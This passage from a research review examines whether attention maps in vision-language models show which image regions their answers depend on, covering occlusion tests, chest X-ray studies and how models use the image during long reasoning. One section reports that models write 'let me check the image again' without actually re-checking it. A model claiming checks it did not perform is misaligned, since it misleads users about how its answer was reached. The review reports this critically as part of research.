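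However, DAID chooses its layers by attention mass and lowered the same average from 32.0% to 23.6%, a larger drop from a similar starting point. On POPE, LaSCD gained more, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 87.2%, while DAID raised it from 81.4% to 85.1%. The two papers' settings differ, so small differences between the methods mean little. The gains also cannot show which account of attention is right, since combining layers may help for reasons unrelated to how a method chose them. Neither result shows that low image attention mass identifies which answers are hallucinated, and the wrong answers in Cao and colleagues' study suggest that it often does not.

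### Missing the difference or misdescribing it

An attention total cannot show whether the model attended to the detail that its text gets wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to check with 3,000 pairs of images whose differences are known, because the researchers recoloured, removed or moved one or more objects in each pair. A model has to find and explain the differences.

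Comparing attention maps with token activation maps revealed two kinds of failure. In perceptual blindness, the model puts almost no attention on the place where the images differ and apparently guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, the model attends to the right place but describes it wrongly, for example by naming the wrong attribute. A heatmap could reveal the first failure but not the second, because it would look as it should for a right answer.

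The benchmark scores suggest that noticing a difference and explaining it are separate abilities. GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models at both, detected that the images differed in 92.5% of cases with several differences, but scored only 58.3% for faithful reasoning. These percentages measure different things, and the first may be generous because every pair contains a difference, so a model that always reported one would score 100%. The faithful reasoning score measures whether the model's explanation matches the actual differences, but not whether it reflects what the answer depended on.

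Lv and colleagues also asked each model whether two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Giving the same answer to both questions is a contradiction. GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones, which the researchers attribute to guessing when the difference is hard to see. But seven of the 12 models had a lower rate on hard pairs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that misses every difference and consistently answers "same" never contradicts itself, so a low rate can also result from failing to see the differences.

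The cause of dissociation is uncertain. Lv and colleagues interpret it as a made-up explanation overriding the visual information. But attention on a red car does not show that the model encoded its colour. The vision encoder may have lost the colour, or the attention heads may have passed on only the car's position. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the model's internal state. In PaliGemma's mistake about the collar, Mann and colleagues found that the probability of the right answer, "Yes", rose over the first ten layers before later layers suppressed it. This is consistent with the model having the information and then losing it, but "Yes" could also have become more probable simply because it is a common answer.

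## Do attention maps show which parts of the image the answer depends on?

An attention map ranks the patches of an image by how much the model attended to them. To learn whether the answer depended on the top-ranked patches, researchers need a second ranking that doesn't come from attention. They can get one from an occlusion test, in which they cover part of the image, run the model again and measure how much less probable its original answer becomes.

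### Covering patches one at a time

In the simplest version, the researcher covers one patch at a time and scores each patch by how much the answer's probability drops. In an invented example, a user asks whether the dog in a photograph of only four patches is wearing a collar, and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90.

| Patch | Attention | Probability of "yes" with the patch covered | Drop |
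|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dog's face | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dog's neck | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The sky gets half the attention, perhaps because it contains a sink, but covering it changes almost nothing. The answer depends mainly on the neck, which comes third in attention. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (4 × 15) = 0.2

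Here n is the number of patches and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. ρ is negative if the more attended patches tend to matter less.

A deletion test instead covers the patches cumulatively, starting with the most attended. In the example, covering the sky and then the face might leave the probability at 0.79, whereas covering the neck first would cut it to 0.30. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds patches. Both tests are usually scored by the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the map is good.

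Occlusion hides a patch from every attention head at once, so any map that highlights the relevant object could do well in these tests, even a hand-drawn box. A good score means that an attention map highlights the parts of the image the answer depends on, not that the attention produced the answer.

### Attention on chest X-rays

In medicine, a convincing heatmap could lead a doctor to trust a wrong answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such maps on chest X-rays in three ways. They asked VLMs yes/no questions about findings such as an enlarged heart, and mapped the attention from the last text token, averaged over heads and over layers 10 to 20. They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, in its original form and in fine-tuned versions that answer more consistently when someone rewords the question. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, another medical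 VLM, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

They first compared the brightest tenth of each map with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays. In the original MedGemma, the overlap score was 0.037 for the real boxes, 0.042 for boxes shifted away from the finding, 0.052 for distant boxes and 0.048 for boxes of random size. The confidence interval for the real boxes (0.031 to 0.044) includes the score for the shifted ones, so attention wasn't clearly lower at the finding, but it wasn't concentrated there either. The pattern was the same in the fine-tuned versions and with other choices of layers.

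For another 643 images, the researchers used exact outlines of the findings. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its weight inside the outline. To check that the test could detect a good map, they also ran it on two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They made the classifiers' heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients. Both classifiers' heatmaps did significantly better than shuffled maps.

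The gap between classifiers and VLMs is narrower than this suggests. DenseNet121's heatmap peaked inside the outline 37.5% of the time and put 20.9% of its weight there. Attention in MedGemma with all layers fine-tuned scored slightly higher on both measures, at 42.9% and 21.4%. Attention peaked inside the outline only 7.2% of the time in the original MedGemma and never in Qwen3-VL.

For the occlusion test, Sadanandan and Behzadan reused the X-rays with boxes. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches (64 larger ones for Qwen3-VL, to save memory), replaced one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then correlated these effects with the attention map.

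| Model | ρ, attention and occlusion | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Correlations this small mean that attention carries almost no information about which patches matter, not that it is reliably lower on those patches. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not evidence that its attention identifies the patches that matter, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, which left hardly any effect to correlate with. In MedGemma, the occlusion effects fell inside the radiologist's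 box more than the attention did, so the model was apparently using the marked region somewhat more than its attention maps suggest.

Averaging over heads may have hidden better maps, since a few selected heads locate objects far better than the average in ordinary photographs. But in MedGemma, five other heatmap methods, some based on attention and some not, had correlations with occlusion of no more than about 0.05.

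Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every VLM they evaluated failed at least one of the three tests, while the classifiers passed all of them. The conclusion about the VLMs is well supported. For the classifiers, their figures come from the outlines and, for DenseNet121, from an insertion test, where adding patches in the heatmap's order gave an area of 0.690, against 0.666 for random order. They don't give the correlation between heatmap and single-patch occlusion for either classifier, so it is unclear whether a classifier's heatmap would have done better on this most direct test.

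### Making the expert's box a fair reference

A radiologist's box marks where the finding is, but the model may have used a different part of the image. If a model recognises an enlarged heart from something outside the box, a faithful map will miss the box and score poorly.

Vision-language models often seem to answer correctly without the relevant part of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out the region that radiologists had marked on 452 X-rays. Most of each model's correct answers stayed the same. The share that changed was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma-4-26B and 17.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

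Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this problem by discarding the cases where the marked region didn't matter. They asked six open-weight VLMs whether an X-ray showed evidence of a given finding, then kept a case only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer flipped when RadEdit, an image generator for X-rays, redrew the marked region without the finding.
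3. Its answer stayed the same when RadEdit redrew the area outside the marked region.

After this filter, the expert's box is a fairer reference because the answer is known to depend on something inside it, so a heatmap that misses the box entirely can no longer be correct. The box still isn't a perfect reference, because a model may depend on only one corner of a large box. A map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but would overlap poorly with the box.

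The filter left 3,940 cases across all the models, about half with direct answers and half with step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues turned the heatmap from each of 11 existing methods into a box and compared it with the expert's box. On direct answers, the average IoU on the three source datasets was 15.9%, 6.9% and 14.3% for attention, and 22.2%, 13.6% and 20.6% for occlusion.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because the size of the marked region varies so much. One method, which weights attention by gradients, had a recall of almost exactly 100%, so its boxes virtually always contained the entire marked region. These boxes probably covered nearly the whole X-ray, which makes them a useful baseline. The table gives the share of each method's box that lay inside the expert's box.

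| Dataset | Nearly the whole X-ray | Attention | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 39% | 48% | 60% |
| VinDR-CXR | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| PadChest-GR | 23% | 31% | 44% |

Attention maps are 1.2 to 1.4 times as precise as highlighting the whole image, and occlusion maps are 1.5 to 2.9 times as precise. So attention contains some information about the region that matters, but not enough for a doctor to rely on. Choosing a better brightness threshold for each model raised attention's average IoU from 14.0% to 25.3%, but precision fell, so the gain came mostly from larger boxes.

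The comparison somewhat favours occlusion and MedFocus, the researchers' own method, because both work by changing the image and the filter keeps cases where editing the image changes the answer. MedFocus divides an X-ray into named anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blacks out each region or group of regions, and picks the one whose removal makes the model's original output least probable. Its IoU was 54.3% on ImaGenome, which also supplied its list of regions, but only 14.9% on VinDR-CXR, barely above plain occlusion's score there.

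Because of the filter, the results describe how well heatmaps work only when a model gets the answer right and clearly depends on the marked region. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly, only 2.3% of cases passed.

### A module trained to find the evidence

Attention can score well on a masking test when researchers train a module for the purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a sub-question that it needs to check against the image, the grounder attends to the image and produces 32 vectors, which the model takes as input before it continues.

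One test of the grounder's attention used V\* Bench, which asks about fine details and the relative positions of objects. With the whole image visible, the model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Masking the regions that the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy to 36.5%, a drop of 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points. The 47.3-point drop is more than four times what Mann and colleagues found when they masked the most-attended patches in models without a grounder.

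This is strong evidence that the grounder's map picks out the parts of the image that the answers need. But the map comes from the grounder's own cross-attention layer, not from the language model's attention heads, so the result doesn't show that ordinary attention maps do the same. During training, Zhu and colleagues gave the model a small bonus for correct answers when the grounder's map resembled one from SigLIP, a separate vision-language model. They didn't test masking the regions that SigLIP highlighted. If doing so also lowered the score by about 47 points, the test would mainly show that the grounder had learned to find the relevant object, which is what the bonus rewards.

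The random control may also be too easy. Randomly chosen regions are likely to be scattered, while attended regions tend to cluster, and a cluster is more likely to hide a small object completely. A randomly placed block with the same shape as the attended cluster would be a stricter comparison.

### Building the map from answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes a map that doesn't use attention at all. The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The strip's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

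p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's scores for the two words. The cell where row i crosses column j then gets

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

If the dog's row scores 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. A cell in the same row whose column scores 0.1 gets 0.09. An 8×8 map takes 16 runs of the model, while occlusion on the same grid takes 65 (one for each cell and one for the full image).

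Occlusion measures whether a patch is necessary, given everything else in the image, while AnswerMap measures whether a strip is sufficient for the model to recognise something. Because AnswerMap uses the model's answers to new questions about cropped images, its map could differ from the regions the original answer depended on.

The researchers therefore checked the maps with a deletion test. They greyed out the 8 highest-ranked of the 64 cells in each map and counted how many of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers changed.

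| Map that chose the cells | Questions about text in photographs | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention beat random cells on questions about text but not on questions about objects and relations, even though the researchers had picked its best layer in advance. They also asked the model to point at an object and checked whether each map was bright at that point. On this test, where chance is 0.5, AnswerMap scored 0.82, occlusion 0.65 and attention 0.38. Attention did better in Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring 0.63.

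AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion in the deletion test shrinks to less than a point in the three other models the researchers tried, two larger Qwen3-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B. Stronger reasons to use it are that it is fast and needs only the probabilities of two words. The researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol, a closed model, through its public interface. Because the method scores rows and columns, it can wrongly mark empty areas. If two dogs stand in opposite corners of a photograph, two rows and two columns score highly, and the map marks all four places where they cross, including the two empty ones.

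A further experiment covered cases where a model said an object was in the picture. Greying out the region the attention map highlighted changed 41.0% of these answers when the object was there and 69.5% when the model had hallucinated it. Greying out random cells changed 1.4% and 11.2%, respectively. The hallucinated answers therefore also depended on particular parts of the image and weren't simply guesses from the question.

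### What occlusion can get wrong

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike most pictures in a model's training data, so the answer may change because the square looks strange and not because of what it hides. Researchers can check for this by trying other coverings. In the AnswerMap tests, blurring the cells changed 54.0% of answers and greying them changed 53.4%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried different coverings, and attention did not correlate positively with occlusion under any of them.

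Realistic edits can work worse than black boxes. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the black boxes in MedFocus with anatomy redrawn by RadEdit, the average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. An editing model may leave traces of the finding or alter something else, whereas a black box removes everything beneath it.

Another safeguard is to cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tried two such areas. In Qwen3-VL-32B, covering the marked region changed 17.5% of correct answers, compared with 9.8% for a far corner and 13.5% for a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The effect specific to the marked region was therefore 7.7 points measured against the corner, or 4.0 against the matching position. The matching position can be too strict a control, though. Fluid in the lungs often affects both sides, so the mirrored area may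 contain evidence too. For that finding, covering the mirrored area changed at least a third of correct answers in each of the VLMs that used the image.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose a picture shows two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog. Covering either one leaves the other visible, so both get a score of zero, even though the answer depends on the pair. Covering groups of patches helps, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all. The X-ray results show some sign of this problem. Some findings had several marked boxes, and Lotfinia and colleagues covered only one at a time. When they counted only findings with a single box, the share of changed answers rose from 29.8% to 37.6% in Gemma-4-26B but fell from 17.5% to 13.3% in Qwen3-VL-32B, so redundancy can't be the only difference between findings with one box and findings with several.

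A model may also answer from the question alone. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, correctly answered 91.8% of the questions about the 452 marked X-rays because it nearly always answered "yes" and every one of those X-rays showed the finding. In a broader test, the researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. The three VLMs that used the image still repeated about half of their originally correct answers. Not all of these repeated answers came from the question alone, since a model may misread the new X-ray. But when an answer does come from the question alone, covering patches will have no effect, and we can't learn anything about attention by comparing the results with an attention map.

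In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) see this as a reason to stop testing the image on its own. In their example, the model is asked "Is there a tennis racket?" and covering the racket hardly lowers its confidence, so a heatmap that perfectly highlights the racket gets a bad score. Whether that score is unfair depends on what the heatmap is meant to explain. If the model would have answered "yes" with the racket covered, the racket is a plausible explanation of the answer but not obviously a faithful one.

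Their alternative measures how much the image and the text contribute together beyond what each contributes alone:

interaction = f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither)

where f is the model's confidence in its answer. These invented numbers show the difference between a question that the text can answer and one that needs both.

| Available to the model | Text is enough | Both are needed |
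|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages this quantity for one patch and one word over every combination of the other patches and words, which is impossible to compute for a real image. Ky and colleagues instead take the patches and words that an explanation method ranks highest, compute the interaction as they add or remove more of them, and average the results. On 200 examples, their measure had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a coarse version of the Shapley index and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

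They used it to compare eight explanation methods in three VLMs. Random rankings scored 0.073. AttnLRP, which traces contributions back through the network, did best with 0.102, followed by attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, with 0.101. Token activation maps, which don't use attention weights, scored 0.081.

This seems to contradict the AnswerMap tests, where rollout did barely better than chance at choosing cells (9.5% of answers changed on questions about text, against 8.2% for random cells). But Ky and colleagues' measure scores a method's rankings of patches and words together, and they found that how well a method ranked patches was almost unrelated to how well it ranked words (a Kendall's τ of −0.06). Rollout could lead because it ranks words well, and still be poor at identifying which parts of the image matter.

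## Does the image keep supporting the text through a long chain of reasoning?

Covering part of an image before a model starts to write can show that the answer depends on that part, but not when the model uses it. The timing matters most for models that write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and can exceed a thousand tokens. The model may use the image throughout this reasoning, or it may use it only in the first few sentences and then work from its own text.

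### Attention to the image falls

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, recorded attention in eight open-weight VLMs as they reasoned through four sets of questions about images. Averaged over all layers and heads, the share of attention on the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept rising. The highest image attention in any single head also fell, so averaging alone does not explain the decline. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, saw a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they call temporal visual forgetting.

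Part of the decline occurs because each generated token adds to the number of tokens that share the model's attention. Suppose an image has 500 tokens, the question has 100, and every token always gets the same attention score. The image's share of attention is 500 / 600 = 0.83 at the first generated token, then falls to 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 after 400 tokens and 500 / 2,000 = 0.25 after 1,400. This dilution can't explain the early rise, but it would produce a long decline in any model that writes long replies. The later parts of Sammani and Deligiannis's curves also come only from long replies, which may answer harder questions.

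Wang and colleagues compared image attention late in a reply with image attention early in it. The ratio of late to early attention averaged 0.680 when the answer was right and 0.532 when it was wrong. Reduced attention to the image might cause errors. But if the model writes more on harder questions, the wrong replies would also be longer, which would lower their ratio just by spreading attention over more text.

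Even if attention to the image really does decline, the image may still support the text indirectly. Once a model has written that a triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 4, it can work out the area from those words. The area still depends on the image, because a different triangle would have led to different numbers. Low attention could also mean that the model needs the image and is failing to use it. *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention values alone cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires removing the image and checking how the model's output changes.

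### Taking the image away partway through

Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the stored keys and values of every image token after the model had generated 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. New tokens could then no longer attend to the image, but the earlier text tokens kept any image information they had already picked up. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B.

| | Image kept | Removed at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
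|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| HallusionBench (illusions) | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Removing the image early substantially lowered scores on three of the four benchmarks, and almost halved the score on LogicVista. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the drop becomes minimal at around 200 tokens, so models don't need to keep the whole image in memory after that.

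Some of this recovery probably occurs because many replies have already ended, since removing the image at token 200 can't affect a reply that ends after 150 tokens. The researchers report how much of the prompt each removal saved, counting zero for any reply that had already ended or that became longer than it was with the image. For Qwen3-VL-32B on HallusionBench, the saving fell from 53.1% at token 50 to 1.3% at token 300, so by then there were few replies left to test. On LogicVista, the saving was still 28.2% at token 300, and accuracy was 4 points below normal.

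That is the clearest sign of late dependence in the data, but it comes from one model. The other seven stayed within a point of their normal LogicVista scores when the image was removed at token 300. For most of them the saving was also small, so this is weak evidence that they could do without the image. The exception is Qwen3-VL-2B, which saved 26.5% and lost only 0.2 points, but it normally answered just a third of the questions correctly.

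Results on video were similar. On MVBench, a test of reasoning about events in time, Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B scored no worse when the video was removed after 50 tokens, while Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.0% to 62.5%. The claim that models can discard the video early without affecting performance therefore holds better for the smaller models, though they also started with lower scores and had less room to fall.

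The answer may also be settled long before the reasoning ends. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal state and stops the reasoning once an answer seems available. Across four VLMs, it shortened the reasoning by 79.1% on MMStar and 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and average accuracy rose by about three points on each. If the last three-quarters of a chain of thought adds nothing to the answer, removing the image during that part will do little harm to accuracy, even if the text there depends on the image.

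The reasoning still helps. Without it, the models in the same experiments scored 87.2% to 91.4% on four separate visual tasks, but only 58.6% on a two-choice question that combined them. Reasoning raised a stricter score on the combined questions, based on matched pairs of images, by 40.8 points. Apparently, the models could make each visual judgement immediately but needed to write out their reasoning to combine them.

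### Finding the least access a model needs

Osaka and colleagues varied how many layers of a model could use the image, and how far into the reply, in a procedure they call Visual Access Sweep. They let only the first N generated tokens attend to the image, and only in the first L layers. They then looked for the visual access boundary, the smallest amount of access that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of normal.

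Most of the tests used synthetic pictures of six or seven coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many green objects are in the image?" and five possible answers. The models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. The table shows the last layer in which the models needed access to the image when counting colours.

| Model | Layers in model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
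|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 25 | 34 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 | 21 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 43 | 52 | 183 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 20 | 26 | 105 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 36 | 36 | 75 |
| InternVL3-38B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 66 |

Replies with a chain of thought were about 50 times as long as direct answers, but the boundary never moved by more than nine layers. The researchers concluded that chain of thought works mainly through further computation on what the model has already taken from the image, rather than by re-reading the image.

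The layer boundaries in the table show where in the network the models need the image, but not how long they keep needing it during a chain of reasoning. For example, a model that reads the image at every token, but only in its first 52 layers, has a boundary at layer 52.

Direct and chain-of-thought answers look most alike under a lenient test. Osaka and colleagues report that, in the larger models, the layer after which the image can be blocked differs by at most two between them, but this test only required chain of thought to come within 5 points of the direct answer's accuracy. On colours, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 80% directly and 95% with chain of thought, so blocking could cut the chain-of-thought score to 75%, erasing the whole benefit of reasoning, and still pass. When chain of thought had to stay within 5 points of its own 95%, the boundary moved from layer 43 to layer 52. At least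 some of the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on reading the image in those extra layers.

The best evidence on how long a model needs the image comes from a test of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 100 yes/no questions about real photographs. When the model reasoned before answering, it needed the image only for about the first 32 tokens and in the first 28 layers. But reasoning didn't improve accuracy on these questions (80% correct, against 84% for direct answers), so the test can't show how long the image matters when reasoning does help.

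The result about depth is firmer because it held under two controls, one that blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image in the same late layers and one that sent the displaced attention to a dummy token instead of to the text. Sammani and Deligiannis also found that Qwen3-VL-32B lost only 0.1 points on WeMath when they removed the image tokens from the last ten layers, but 20.4 when they removed them from the last 15. The final layers of these models seem to make little use of the image at any point in a reply.

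Reasoning also depends on whether the model can put what it sees into words. In Qwen2.5-VL, chain of thought generally helped most with attributes the model could name reliably, such as colour, and least with those it named badly, such as the angle of a shape. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B the true attributes as text instead of the image, chain of thought helped with all of them. A simple classifier could recover angle, size and location from the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-32B much more accurately than the model could name them, so information from the image can be present in the model without being available to its reasoning.

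### Writing the facts down

A later version of the paper, retitled *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, instead reports that chain-of-thought answers lose accuracy when generated tokens can't attend to the image, and that the loss depends on what the model has already written.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had already identified which quarter of a picture contained the only red triangle. For a follow-up question, it had to count the blue objects in that quarter, which held two objects besides the triangle. Osaka and colleagues blocked access to the image either just before the model wrote the colour of one of those two objects, or just after its text contained enough information to answer the question. They also varied whether the question's tokens could attend to the image while the model read the prompt.

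| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Blocked before the colours | Blocked after the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Question could read the image | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Question could not read the image | 29.0 | 1.4 |

The model needed the image until it had written down the facts it was going to count, and hardly needed it after that. The larger loss in the second row suggests that the question's tokens normally carry some of the image content, as they did in InternVL2-76B.

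In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the image instead of blocking it. They swapped the stored image tokens for those of a picture whose objects had different colours, and left the text's stored values unchanged. This pushed the model's answers towards the count in the new picture only if the swap happened before the model had written the colours. Swapping in a picture that was changed elsewhere but had the same count lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so damage from the swap alone does not explain the effect.

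This helps explain why cutting access to the image at a fixed token gives such mixed results. After 64 tokens, some replies had already stated both colours and others had said nothing useful. When the question text had access to the image, all 42 correct replies that had stated the colours stayed correct after the model lost the image. When the question text had no access and the reply had said nothing useful, the number of correct answers fell from 62 to 29. A cut at token 200 on LogicVista presumably also comes before the model has written down what it needs in some replies and after it has in others.

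Osaka and colleagues acknowledge that writing the colours may not be what ends the model's dependence on the image, because by then the model has also generated more text and may have settled on an answer. The pattern is also weaker in InternVL3-14B, where a written description of the colours made the image unnecessary for a single question but made little difference for follow-up questions. It is weaker on real photographs too, where the loss was small even without a description, as long as the question tokens could attend to the image.

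The researchers used a fixed rule to decide when the text was sufficient. The rule compared each statement with the known contents of the picture, which is a way to judge a chain of thought step by step without using attention. It can catch a wrong colour or an invented object in the middle of the reasoning, even if the final answer is right. But, like the faithful reasoning score in *SPD-Faith Bench*, it doesn't show what the answer depended on, because a correct statement may be a lucky guess or the model may ignore it in later steps.

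### "Let me check the image again"

Many models write that they are going back to the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do look again. The researchers let a model reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. A model that checked should detect the conflict with its earlier reasoning and correct itself.

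The test used 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks. Annotators used an image generator to alter the detail that determined the answer, such as a number in a diagram. Shi and colleagues tested "instruct" models, trained to follow instructions, and "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering.

| Accuracy on the second image | Instruct, shown alone | Instruct, after swap | Thinking, shown alone | Thinking, after swap |
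|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% | 49.6% | 81.1% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% | 29.0% | 79.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 27.4% |

Every model did much worse after the swap. The summary's description of thinking models as "nearly 3x more vulnerable" fits the three larger Qwen3-VL models but not the full set of 15. Across that set, the average drop was 43.8 points for thinking models and 23.1 for instruct models, a ratio of 1.9. Thinking models dropped further partly because they started with higher scores. Two thinking models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28.6% and 27.5% after the swap, close to the original model's 29.4%.

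The added sentence does not explain the low accuracy. Models often wrote such remarks unprompted, and accuracy was about the same or lower when Shi and colleagues swapped the image at one of those points. The earlier reasoning affects accuracy more. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% when given none of its earlier reasoning and 34.1% when given all of it, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more.

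The models could still read the new image. When a user sent a separate message asking them to look again, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4% and the 8B thinking model to 67.5%. A new message also ends the old reply and lets the model start another, so the request to look again may not explain the whole recovery.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to too little attention to the image. They report a "negligible" shift in attention after the model's own remark, but their figures show a larger one. At layer 55 of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, average image attention rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's remark and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request (presumably percentages). At layer 57, it ended up almost the same in both cases, at 1.20 and 1.21. Accuracy was 34.1% after the model's remark and 85.4% after the user's request, so the amount of attention in these layers can't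 explain the accuracy gap by itself.

An intervention gives better evidence that attention plays some part in whether these models notice the change. The researchers doubled the attention weights on image tokens in every head while the model continued after the swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% in the instruct version. The thinking model's gain was less than half of the accuracy it had lost.

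A model that fails the swap test may still have based its original reasoning on the original image. When it keeps the old answer, it is relying on facts it read from the first picture and wrote down, just as in the counting experiments. Outside an experiment, the picture never changes halfway through a reply, so relying on what it wrote is usually harmless unless what it wrote is wrong. A model that misread a 5 as a 6 is unlikely to catch the mistake by saying it will check, and saying so isn't evidence that it checked.

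### Training models to keep looking

If attention to the image fades, one remedy is to train the model to sustain it. Wang and colleagues developed a reinforcement learning method called VGPO to do this. It builds on GRPO, which has the model write several replies to each question and makes the more successful ones more likely. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same credit A, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one.

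VGPO gives more weight to tokens that seem connected to the image. It compares the internal state h at each generated token with μ, a weighted average of the states of the image tokens:

ρ = (cos(h, μ) + 1) / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Near the end of a reply, the tokens with the highest ρ get an extra boost that grows with their position, to make up for the usual decline. The credit for each token then becomes

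A × (1 + ψ) × (1 + φ)

where ψ is positive if the token scores above the average for its reply, and φ is positive if the reply scores above the average for that question. With ψ = 0.3 and φ = 0.1, a credit of 1 becomes 1.43. A credit of −1 becomes −1.43, so in a wrong reply the same tokens get more blame. The method therefore makes the model learn more from tokens that resemble the image, in both directions, and does not simply reward looking.

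The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, for comparison.

| | Six mathematics benchmarks | Four benchmarks that depend heavily on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DAPO | 63.8% | 59.6% |
| VGPO | 66.6% | 63.3% |

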